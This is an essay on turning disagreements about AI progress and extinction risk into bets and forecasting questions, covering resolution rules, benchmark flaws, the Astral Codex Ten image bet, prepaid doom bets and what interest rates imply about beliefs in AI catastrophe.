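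The result is stronger evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. Given his 8% probability that AI would win by 2025, consistency would have required him to lower his estimate to 23.7% if it hadn't, since 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%.

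But the bet was about one ability, and AI could reach the level the bet required through either steady or sudden progress. It didn't test whether AI would want what people want, or whether people would have time to correct their mistakes.

The olympiad was also a noisy test of the ability Christiano had in mind. He was most confident that AI would struggle with the hardest problem in each contest, and gave it a 4% chance of solving one by 2025. But an AI could win gold without solving the hardest problem. A former medallist pointed out that in 2015 a program that was good at geometry and algebra might have scored 35 of the 42 points while being far from able to solve the sixth problem. Christiano agreed that winning gold depended a good deal on which problems came up, and that a bet on the hardest problem would too, because the hardest problem for people is sometimes easy for a machine.

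*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes its author's bet with Michael Vassar on the same event, which had clearer terms. They used terms similar to those of a Metaculus question but dropped its requirement that the AI be open source, which would have made the bet depend on a company's decision to publish its model. They also named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to decide the outcome if they disagreed. OpenAI's result came before the deadline. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also ignored the open-source requirement, but they named no judge and did not settle which of two deadlines applied.

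### Betting on economic growth

Economic growth looks like a better subject for a bet, because it is closer to what the two sides disagree about. Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet on it in the discussion under his post. He gave at least a 25% chance that before 2045 the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year in real terms for four years in a row, clearly because of automation. Four such years would make the economy at least 46% larger. Yudkowsky expected the world to end before growth could last that long.

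It was hard to decide how Yudkowsky could win, because if he was right, nobody would be around to pay him. Christiano suggested that he could win shortly before the end, once four years of fast growth had become impossible. This might happen if the economy grew by less than 10% one year and by 50% the next. They never made the bet, which Christiano called "kind of unsatisfying" because the conditions were rather arbitrary and Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

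The adversarial collaboration included a similar question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It was the most informative question for the concerned participants, at 8.9% of the maximum value of information. The two camps also disagreed about how likely such growth was, at 43% against 2%. Learning the answer should nevertheless push the median pair further apart.

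Some concerned participants thought fast growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI. Xander put the risk at 35% and said the estimate would fall to about 25% if humanity survived a year of such growth. If Xander shared the concerned camp's median forecast of a 43% chance of fast growth, the estimate would have to rise to 42.5% in the absence of that growth.

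Learning that the economy stayed normal can be a reason to worry more, because under the question's rules, an extinction before any year of fast growth counts as a no. A no therefore covers both a world where AI was never very powerful and a world where AI killed everyone first, the two outcomes the camps are arguing about. A sceptic who bet against fast growth would win in both.

Smaller amounts of growth are easier to bet on but matter less. The participants also considered whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 10%, a large enough difference for a bet. But the question had no value of information for the median person in either camp. Many participants pointed out that the US had grown that fast during the internet boom of the late 1990s, so similar growth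 wouldn't tell them much about AI.

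## Writing the rules that settle a question

After two people find a question they disagree on, they still have to agree how to settle it. Christiano and Yudkowsky named no judge and left two possible deadlines open. This did no harm only because OpenAI's result met both deadlines. The rules of a good question cover six points in advance. Most of the examples below come from football and ice hockey questions that an AI system wrote for *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026).

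1. Name the measurement. The football question asked whether any Atlético Madrid player would be among the top three goal scorers in Spain's league.
2. Name the source, in this case the league's official statistics page.
3. Give the date and the time zone. The deadline was 23:59:59 Central European Time on December 31, 2025.
4. Decide what happens if the source disappears or changes. A second source can take over, or the organisers can void the question, so that nobody gets a score.
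5. Deal with the edge cases. Two players might tie for third place. The ice hockey question, about whether Toronto would lead its division, specified the league's own tie-breaking procedure.
6. Name the person who decides if people still disagree.

### Two drafts of a claim about office work

The claim "AI agents will do real office work by 2028" is ambiguous. An agent is an AI system that works through a task of many steps by itself. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and METR's time horizon will grow eightfold between those dates if it keeps doubling every four months. An optimist could also say the claim is already true, because an agent that sorts an accountant's files is doing real office work.

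A first draft fixes the date and sets a standard:

> By December 31, 2028, an AI agent will be able to do a day's work in an office as well as an employee.

This leaves open which job the agent has to do, how often it has to succeed, and whether anyone may correct it along the way. If a company released a video of one successful day, the optimist and the sceptic would disagree about whether it counted.

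A second draft replaces the standard with a number:

> By 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2028, an AI agent will have scored at least 95% on OSWorld, according to the benchmark's official leaderboard.

Now anyone can check the answer, but the draft has no rule for a leaderboard that closes or a score that changes. In the AI Digest survey, the best OSWorld score for 2025 was first recorded as 66.3%. The figure rose to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis of the survey, so the answer to a question with a 70% threshold would have changed from no to yes. Worse, OSWorld consists of 361 fairly simple tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and hardly anyone who talks about real office work means tasks like these.

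### When the source changes

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' powers of persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it uses to track such risks, and the question ended without an answer.

The organisers could have written a different rule for this case. If a missing rating had counted as "not high", the question would have resolved no, and the median forecasts for OpenAI's four ratings would have had an average Brier score of 0.23. If instead a panel had applied OpenAI's old definition and found that a model met it, the average would have been 0.28. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the choice of rule could have determined whether the respondents did better or worse than that. Any of the rules would have been reasonable, but only if the organisers chose it before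 they knew how it would affect the scores.

SWE-bench Verified, the survey's set of 500 programming problems, still produced scores, but they stopped measuring how well the most advanced models could code. A model passes a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions.

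Those 82 or so flawed problems make up 16% of the set, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. This may be why the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, below the median forecast of 88%. Epoch AI had doubted that flaws could explain the shortfall, because earlier analyses put the share of bad problems at 5 to 10%.

Other scores were too high because models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from its training data about a later version of the software. A question about whether any model would reach 90% could still resolve without dispute, but the answer would reveal little about how well AI writes software.

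In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, so any question that relied on its announcements lost its source. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Question writers who took this advice had less than five months before OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, on July 8 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. A second audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. The best score had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though the maximum would have been about 70% if all the broken tasks were impossible. The score could go higher partly because some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete solutions could pass.

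Even a sound benchmark doesn't produce one official score. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself, using 484 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a major upgrade in February 2026 to the software that models use to solve them, so the same model could score differently in January and March. The "best score" is also only the best anyone has measured. The survey's result for RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. A question about a benchmark should specify the version, the tester, the number of attempts and the last day on which a correction counts.

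### The image-generator bet

Scott Alexander's bet on image generators had a date, exact wording and a judge, and people still argued about who had won. In June 2022 the best systems mixed up the parts of complicated scenes. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this soon. A reader called Vitor thought a real solution would need AI that understood the world, and the two bet $100.

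Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of a bet on image generation. On June 1, 2025, the best image generator would get five descriptions and produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three descriptions, at least one image was correct "in every particular". If the bettors disagreed, the blogger Gwern would decide.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had got three scenes right: a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Imagen did not produce images of people, so he had asked for robots instead. He accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it was wearing a little hat.

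Surge AI, a company whose staff rate the output of AI systems, showed the images to ten raters. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because the bell looked like a globe and might not have been attached to the tail. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Vitor didn't concede, and in October Alexander withdrew his claim, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes* records.

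Later image generators did better, but people still scored them differently. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* credits Google's Imagen 3 with four scenes out of five. Alexander, reviewing a December 2024 claim about the same model, gave it three.

| Date | Image generator | Alexander's count | Other people's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | 1, with one tie |
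| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | none | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | 4 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | the judge agreed that he had won |

A good way to judge a borderline image is to show it to people who haven't seen the description and ask them what is in it. They don't know what the picture is supposed to show, so they can't talk themselves into seeing it. Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, did this with two images, as he explains in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024). In one, people saw a fox floating beside the astronaut who was supposed to be holding it. In the other, they saw a tongue or a cherry where there should have been lipstick.

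Vitor came to think that the terms were too easy. In a comment on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he objected that Alexander could use the best of ten images. If each image has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The chance of getting at least three of the five scenes is then 99%, compared with 6% if only one image is allowed per scene. Two people could discuss whether "AI can draw these scenes" without noticing that one meant the best of ten images and the other meant a single image.

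This didn't matter, because GPT-4o got all five scenes right at the first attempt. Gwern even accepted the colour of the basketball, reasoning that the whole picture had a yellow tint.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but rejected the original announcement's suggestion that AI had "mastered" this kind of drawing. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their systems on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also published a failed attempt of his own to generate a fox holding a basketball and reading a newspaper.

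Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also succeeded with a new scene Marcus made up, in which a scientist at a nightclub had a red basketball balanced on a blue frisbee. But Marcus is right that the rules tested five particular scenes, while the argument was about scenes in general. The two men could have avoided much of this problem by having someone else write new descriptions on the day of the test. Marcus's own prediction, that failures will "still be easy to find at the end of 2027", also needs rules, because he doesn't say how many attempts would make a failure easy to find.

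### Letting one person decide

A question writer can avoid defining something difficult by naming a person whose opinion decides the outcome. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) left the decision to "Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The community forecast was 90%, but Chen found only two correct scenes, so the question resolved no and the forecast received a Brier score of 0.81. Forecasters had to predict both how good image generators would get and how strict Chen would be, and the score doesn't show which of the two they got wrong.

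A judge may also become unavailable. When Alexander wanted a ruling on Imagen 3, he couldn't reach Chen. The bet could still be settled because its terms also named Gwern, but a question with only one judge should name a substitute.

According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, one forecaster knows of at least five different definitions of human-level AGI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which left the decision to him instead of choosing a definition.

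The 1% and 9% that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for superforecasters and experts are estimates of the chance that Bostrom will affirm by the deadline that AGI exists, not of the chance that it will exist. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will exist by 2030, and a 50% chance that Bostrom would say so in time if it did. If he would never affirm it wrongly, the forecaster should answer 5%. The rule makes the question easy to settle, but it adds uncertainty about Bostrom, who could die, decline to comment, or use a looser definition of AGI than the forecaster's.

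### How often questions cannot be settled

Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that it had commissioned. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Many of the other 42 were not yet due, because the questions looked ahead by anything from six months to more than six years. One was about how much software and information services would contribute to the US economy at the end of 2030. The analysis doesn't give separate figures for ambiguous questions and those still open.

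Metaculus has historically voided about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. At that rate, about nine of the 111 would prove impossible to settle, and the other 33 or so would have been waiting for their dates. This is a rough guess, since questions about AI may be harder to word than questions about elections or sport.

### Questions that AI writes and settles

Careful rules take people a long time to write, so Bosse and his co-authors at the company FutureSearch used AI to write them. Agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and other agents checked whether each question was clear and whether an AI could settle it. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, all due by the end of 2025. Web access was important because earlier versions without it had produced made-up sources and questions about events that had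 already moved to another year.

In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. An expert forecaster then settled a random 100 of the questions by hand, to check both the questions and the answers:

| | Found in 100 questions | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that should have been void | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
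| Wrong decisions by the AI system | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

Bosse and colleagues conclude that their AI's questions are at least as good as those people write for Metaculus. This is plausible but not certain, because the interval for the AI's share of void questions includes Metaculus's 8%. Also, none of the AI's questions ran for much more than three months, so their sources had little time to disappear. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

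One of the three void questions lost its source when a US government shutdown stopped data collection. For the other two, the named sources didn't publish the figures that the rules required. The AI system detected only one of these problems. The Gemini agents tended to accept whatever a search turned up, and on their own would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions.

The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. If the United States attacked Greenland, everybody would hear about it, so the absence of news is enough to answer no. This doesn't work for a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no reports of such additions and got the answer wrong. For an obscure event, the rules should specify which list or database to check, and someone should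 save a copy on the closing date.

Of the four wrong decisions, one was a yes that should have been a no, and another was a no that should have been a yes. A few such errors can noticeably change a good forecaster's score. If a forecaster gives 95% to an event that happens, but the question is wrongly settled as no, their Brier score is 0.90 instead of 0.0025. Reversing 2% of answers would worsen such a forecaster's average score by about 0.018, which is more than the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149) on the full set. The same wrong answers applied to both models, so their order is probably right, but a gap of this size between scores on two different sets of questions could come entirely from mistakes in settling them.

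Still, the expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. Settling all 1,499 this way would have taken about 325 hours. A reasonable compromise is to let AI settle the easy questions and have people check those on which the agents disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

### Precise rules and what people meant

The more exactly a question writer defines a term, the further the definition can move from what people care about. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of defining a "leading lab". A list of today's leaders would miss a newcomer, so the paper uses a definition that covers any lab that has, in the past two years, trained a model using at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run up to that time. This is precise, but it includes labs that few people would call leading, and it depends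 on data about training runs that may not be available in future.

One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers in an index, as the research centre CSET has proposed. For office work, a forecaster might give a 70% chance to a high benchmark score, 40% to a fifth of companies reporting that agents do clerical tasks unsupervised, and 10% to a large fall in the number of clerical jobs. The expected number of yes answers is 1.2 out of three. If only the benchmark question resolves yes, readers will see that AI has advanced further on tests than in offices, which no single question could have shown. But this requires writing three sets of rules, and forecasters can find it dull to answer similar questions.

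A panel of judges can decide cases that nobody foresaw, but its members shouldn't all think alike. In the FutureSearch experiment, the two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent, which had different instructions, on 100 or more. Similar judges are more likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. An odd number of judges also avoids a tie like the one over the llama.

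The easiest remedy is to state what the question is for. If the image bet had included the words "this is about whether AI can put the parts of a scene together", a rater could have accepted a picture that didn't look much like an oil painting, but not one with a bell in the wrong place. Such a statement should apply only where the rules are unclear. Otherwise the losing side can always argue that the result goes against the spirit of the bet.

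A third draft of the claim about office work can use a panel and a stated purpose:

> In November 2028, at least one of five AI agents on public sale will complete 80 or more of 100 office jobs. Twenty employers supply five jobs each, all of which took an employee four to eight hours. Nobody publishes the jobs before the test. Each agent gets one attempt at each job, without help. A job counts as complete if a majority of three managers, who don't know who did the work, would accept it unchanged. If the test has not taken place by March 31, 2029, three people named in advance decide by majority, from published evidence, whether any agent on sale in November 2028 would have passed. If there is no majority, the question is void. The purpose of the question is to find out whether a company could give an agent a day's work as it would give it to a competent new employee. This purpose is considered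 only where the rules above are unclear.

This is much closer to the original claim than a score on OSWorld, but an agent could still pass by luck. An agent whose true success rate on such jobs is 76% has about a one in five chance of completing at least 80 out of 100. If all five agents were that good and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about two in three. The draft also leaves out what the agents cost, as well as meetings, phone calls and projects that last for months.

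The test also doesn't measure whether companies will use the agents. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that new technology often replaces an activity with a different one instead of automating it. Portable music players, for example, gave people something other than a concert. By 2028 companies may have reorganised their offices around agents, so that nobody does the old jobs. The agents could then fail the test while doing a large share of the world's office work. It is also possible that they pass the test but most managers still refuse to rely on them.

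## Setting the terms of a bet on the end of the world

Nobody can collect on an ordinary bet that humanity will go extinct, because nobody would be alive to settle it. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having the optimist pay first. If the world ends, the pessimist has at least had the money to spend, and if it survives, the pessimist pays back a larger sum.

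### Three prepaid bets

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" ends the world before January 1, 2030. The terms settle most edge cases in Caplan's favour. He wins if any biological humans are living on the Earth's surface, and also if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. If either man dies, his heirs take over the bet, but Yudkowsky's heirs owe nothing unless they inherited more than $200.

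The second bet was a hundred times larger. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes an agreement between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn. Colbourn thought that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

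Colbourn then accepted Caplan's terms too. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on January 1, 2030.

All three bets double the money, but over different periods. Doubling in 13 years requires a yearly return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5%.

| Bet | Paid first | Repaid if people survive | Years | Equivalent real interest rate |
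|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 | at least 19% |

(A real interest rate is the rate after subtracting inflation.)

### Why the chance of extinction drops out

It is tempting to work out from these terms how likely the optimist thinks extinction is. If *p* is the chance that the world ends by 2030, Caplan can expect to get back $200 × (1 − *p*). If his $100 could have earned a real return of *r* a year elsewhere, he breaks even when

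$$p = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}.$$

| Real return available elsewhere | Extinction probability at which Caplan breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

The answer depends so much on the return available elsewhere that Caplan called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

But the calculation wrongly treats the return from the other investment as certain, since no investment is worth anything after the end of the world. If people survive, a bond paying 3% would give Caplan $147 and the bet would give him $200, but if they don't, he gets nothing from either. He should therefore prefer the bet however likely he thinks extinction is, as long as he trusts Yudkowsky to pay.

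The same is true for the pessimist. Commenting on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner objected that the bet was just a loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky had borrowed $100 from a bank at 6%, he would owe $213 in 2030. If prices rise by 3% a year, the bet will require him to repay $294. He repays neither if the world ends, so the bank would have been the better choice however likely he thought doom was. A pessimist gains from a prepaid bet only if it is cheaper than the credit they can get elsewhere.

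The probability of extinction matters to people deciding whether to spend money now or later. Someone with a steady income and no cheaper way to borrow has to weigh each extra dollar today against two dollars in 2030. If they care equally about spending at both times, they should accept Caplan's terms only if they put the chance of extinction before 2030 above 50%.

This weakens one of Caplan's arguments. He says that AI pessimists who took their own view seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But someone who gives extinction a 30% chance by 2030 takes it very seriously and still has no reason to borrow if they must repay double. Caplan's argument works only against people who think the end is both likely and close. Colbourn is one of these, and he did borrow. He put his chance of never having to repay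 Grilo at about 50%, which is the break-even point.

A bet can reveal more if its terms are unlike any a bank would offer. One commenter on Caplan's announcement said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept this only if he thinks the chance of that outcome is below 1%. This bet tests his theory much more directly than the one with Caplan, which he will lose if nobody builds a superintelligence by 2030. However, he may not have thought very hard about it, because the stake was only $10.

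### Default, small stakes and money that comes too late

The optimist still has to worry that the pessimist will survive but not pay. The 27% in the table above is best understood as the highest chance of default that Caplan could accept if bonds paid 3%. In a similar calculation, Grilo assumed that shares would return 5% a year and turn €10,000 into about €12,000, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 on average.

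A pessimist who really expects to die has little reason to save up for the repayment. Another commenter on the 2017 bet pointed out that Yudkowsky's credit risk is therefore linked to how strongly he believes in doom. Collateral would reduce that risk, but it would also remove the pessimist's reason to bet. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 until 2028 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. He offered to bet up to $250,000 and considered using his house as security, but heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He prefers to rely on his reputation, which he says is worth more to him than the money.

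Small stakes avoid some of these difficulties but create others. For most professionals, $200 over 13 years is too little to show sincerity, and one commenter thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men would remember to settle up. Yudkowsky said the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he thought, as a joke, of using Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

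Cash may also be of little use to a pessimist who wants to prevent the catastrophe. Money can help only until the catastrophe becomes unavoidable, which might be years before anyone dies. Colbourn directed the €10,000 to PauseAI because he thought it would do far more good there in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028.

Colbourn also wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said. Readers told him he could have borrowed the same money more cheaply. He had no stable income and so couldn't get a bank loan, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, though he would have risked losing it if its price fell. Even at 15%, a €10,000 loan would have grown to only about €16,700 by January 2028. He also expected his investments to more than double if people survived. If they did, borrowing at 21% might pay off even without a catastrophe. Others in the discussion complained that bets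 become worse evidence of people's beliefs when people accept bad terms for the publicity. That seems right. Colbourn's statement that he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50% is more informative than the terms he accepted.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Everyone who buys a government bond is in Caplan's position, because they pay money now and get more back later if the world survives. A private bet can't reveal the chance of extinction because both sides compare it with market interest rates. But those rates depend on how much people want to save. If many savers expected the world to end, they would spend their money instead, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

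Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in an online essay in January 2023. They pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is

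$$r = \rho + \delta + \frac{g}{\sigma}.$$

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. Growth raises the real interest rate because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. If *ρ* is 1%, *δ* is 0 and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

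A boom and a catastrophe would therefore both raise interest rates, so a high rate can't tell us which one investors expect. Low rates should be evidence against both. But an estimate of extinction has to be very high before it makes a visible difference. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, the formula gives:

| Belief | Addition to the real interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
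| 90% chance of extinction within 10 years | 23 |
| 25% within 30 years | 1.0 |
| 3% by 2100 (the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament) | 0.04 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (the median superforecaster) | 0.005 |

EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 2.63% on November 6 to 2.92% on November 16. That ten-day rise was seven times the whole effect of the experts' 3% estimate, so we can't tell from interest rates whether investors agree with the experts or the superforecasters.

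Real rates are also no longer low. The US 30-year real rate reached a minimum of −0.44% in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate*. In August 2026 the government sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction since October 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). If fear of extinction explained the entire 3.4-point rise, investors would be giving extinction a 64% chance within 30 years.

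The rise in interest rates has much more ordinary explanations. Tipswatch mostly blames an inflation shock for the increase in 2026. A Reuters columnist points to investment in AI, which Goldman Sachs expects to reach $7.6 trillion over five years. Companies that borrow to build data centres push up interest rates whether or not AI is dangerous. In an interview for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Halperin also attributes part of the rise to this spending, but he thinks rates are still far from what a technological singularity would imply. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates, so if investors believed forecasts of 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%.

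The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit on how likely investors think extinction is. Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, reports the latest ten-year real yield, which turns $100 into about $134 over ten years. Even if savers were perfectly patient and expected no growth, that return would compensate them for at most a 25% chance of extinction over the decade. Unless something else is holding rates down, investors as a group don't share Colbourn's view.

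Several things could complicate the link between AI-driven growth and interest rates. In the theory that connects them, uncertainty about future growth makes people save more, which lowers rates. Chow and colleagues also accept that growth might not raise rates if AI kept inventing new goods that people wanted to save up for, though extinction risk still would. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions from different models. Maresca (2025) found that a race to own capital before AI arrives could push rates up well before any breakthrough. In Maresca's newer model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero.

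The best evidence on how investors react does not fit the simple theory, under which good news about AI progress should raise bond yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

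In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If the fall in that chance were the whole explanation and the chance never rose between releases, 30 releases would have lowered the yearly chance by almost three points in total. Investors would then have had to begin with something like a 60% chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years, which is hard to believe.

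Andrews and Farboodi also rule out extinction risk as the only cause by comparing ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds. Both would become worthless if everyone died, so a change in the chance of extinction shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for long-term bonds, so investors must have changed their minds about futures in which people survive.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a more mundane explanation. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt. Investors who became more optimistic about AI might therefore accept lower yields. If this is right, falling yields could reflect confidence in AI, and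 the simple theory predicts the wrong direction for yields when the amount of growth is modest.

Markets might also miss a coming catastrophe altogether. Traders usually correct a wrong price because they can profit from it. A trader who thinks interest rates are too low can bet that they will rise, but wins only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, adds that no financial analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%.

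### Shares in AI companies

Share prices seem a more natural place to look for beliefs about AI. *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* argues that if superintelligence had even a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, investors should be desperate to own the companies most likely to build it, because such a company could capture a large part of the world's output.

Chow and colleagues think share prices are a poor guide because rapid growth raises future profits but also raises interest rates, which make those profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in 20 years is worth $55 now at an interest rate of 3%, and $15 at 10%. At the higher rate, the profit would have to be 3.7 times as large to leave the share price unchanged. Halperin adds that competition could keep AI companies from making much money, as it did with Uber and Lyft, and that the two leading AI labs are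 not on the stock market. Nvidia's shares fell by 2% when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear effect of model releases on Nvidia's shares or on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

Some pessimists say they have backed their view with money by buying Nvidia shares. The blog Strange Loop Canon replies that this is a bet on AI becoming important, not on AI being deadly. An optimist would buy the same shares. The blog considers other investments, such as put options, which pay when share prices fall. These could make money for a pessimist who expects the public to panic well before the end. But the options would repeatedly expire while the pessimist waited, and no investment would pay off in time for someone who expects no warning at all.

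### Bets on policies that affect survival

Pessimists can collect on bets about nearer events, such as unemployment. Grilo has since bet the superforecaster David Manheim $2,000 that the US unemployment rate in 2027 will be below 8%. The most interesting version for someone worried about extinction is a bet that a protective policy will pass, because they would win in the futures where they expect to be alive to use the money.

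Suppose a contract pays $1 if the United States bans new AI data centres before 2030. A pessimist gives the ban a 10% chance. She thinks people have a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and her savings will be useful to her only if people survive. The chance that the ban passes and people survive is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The chance that it fails and people survive is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. The ban therefore passes in a quarter of the cases where people survive, so she should be willing to pay up to 25 cents for a contract, even though she thinks the ban is only 10% likely.

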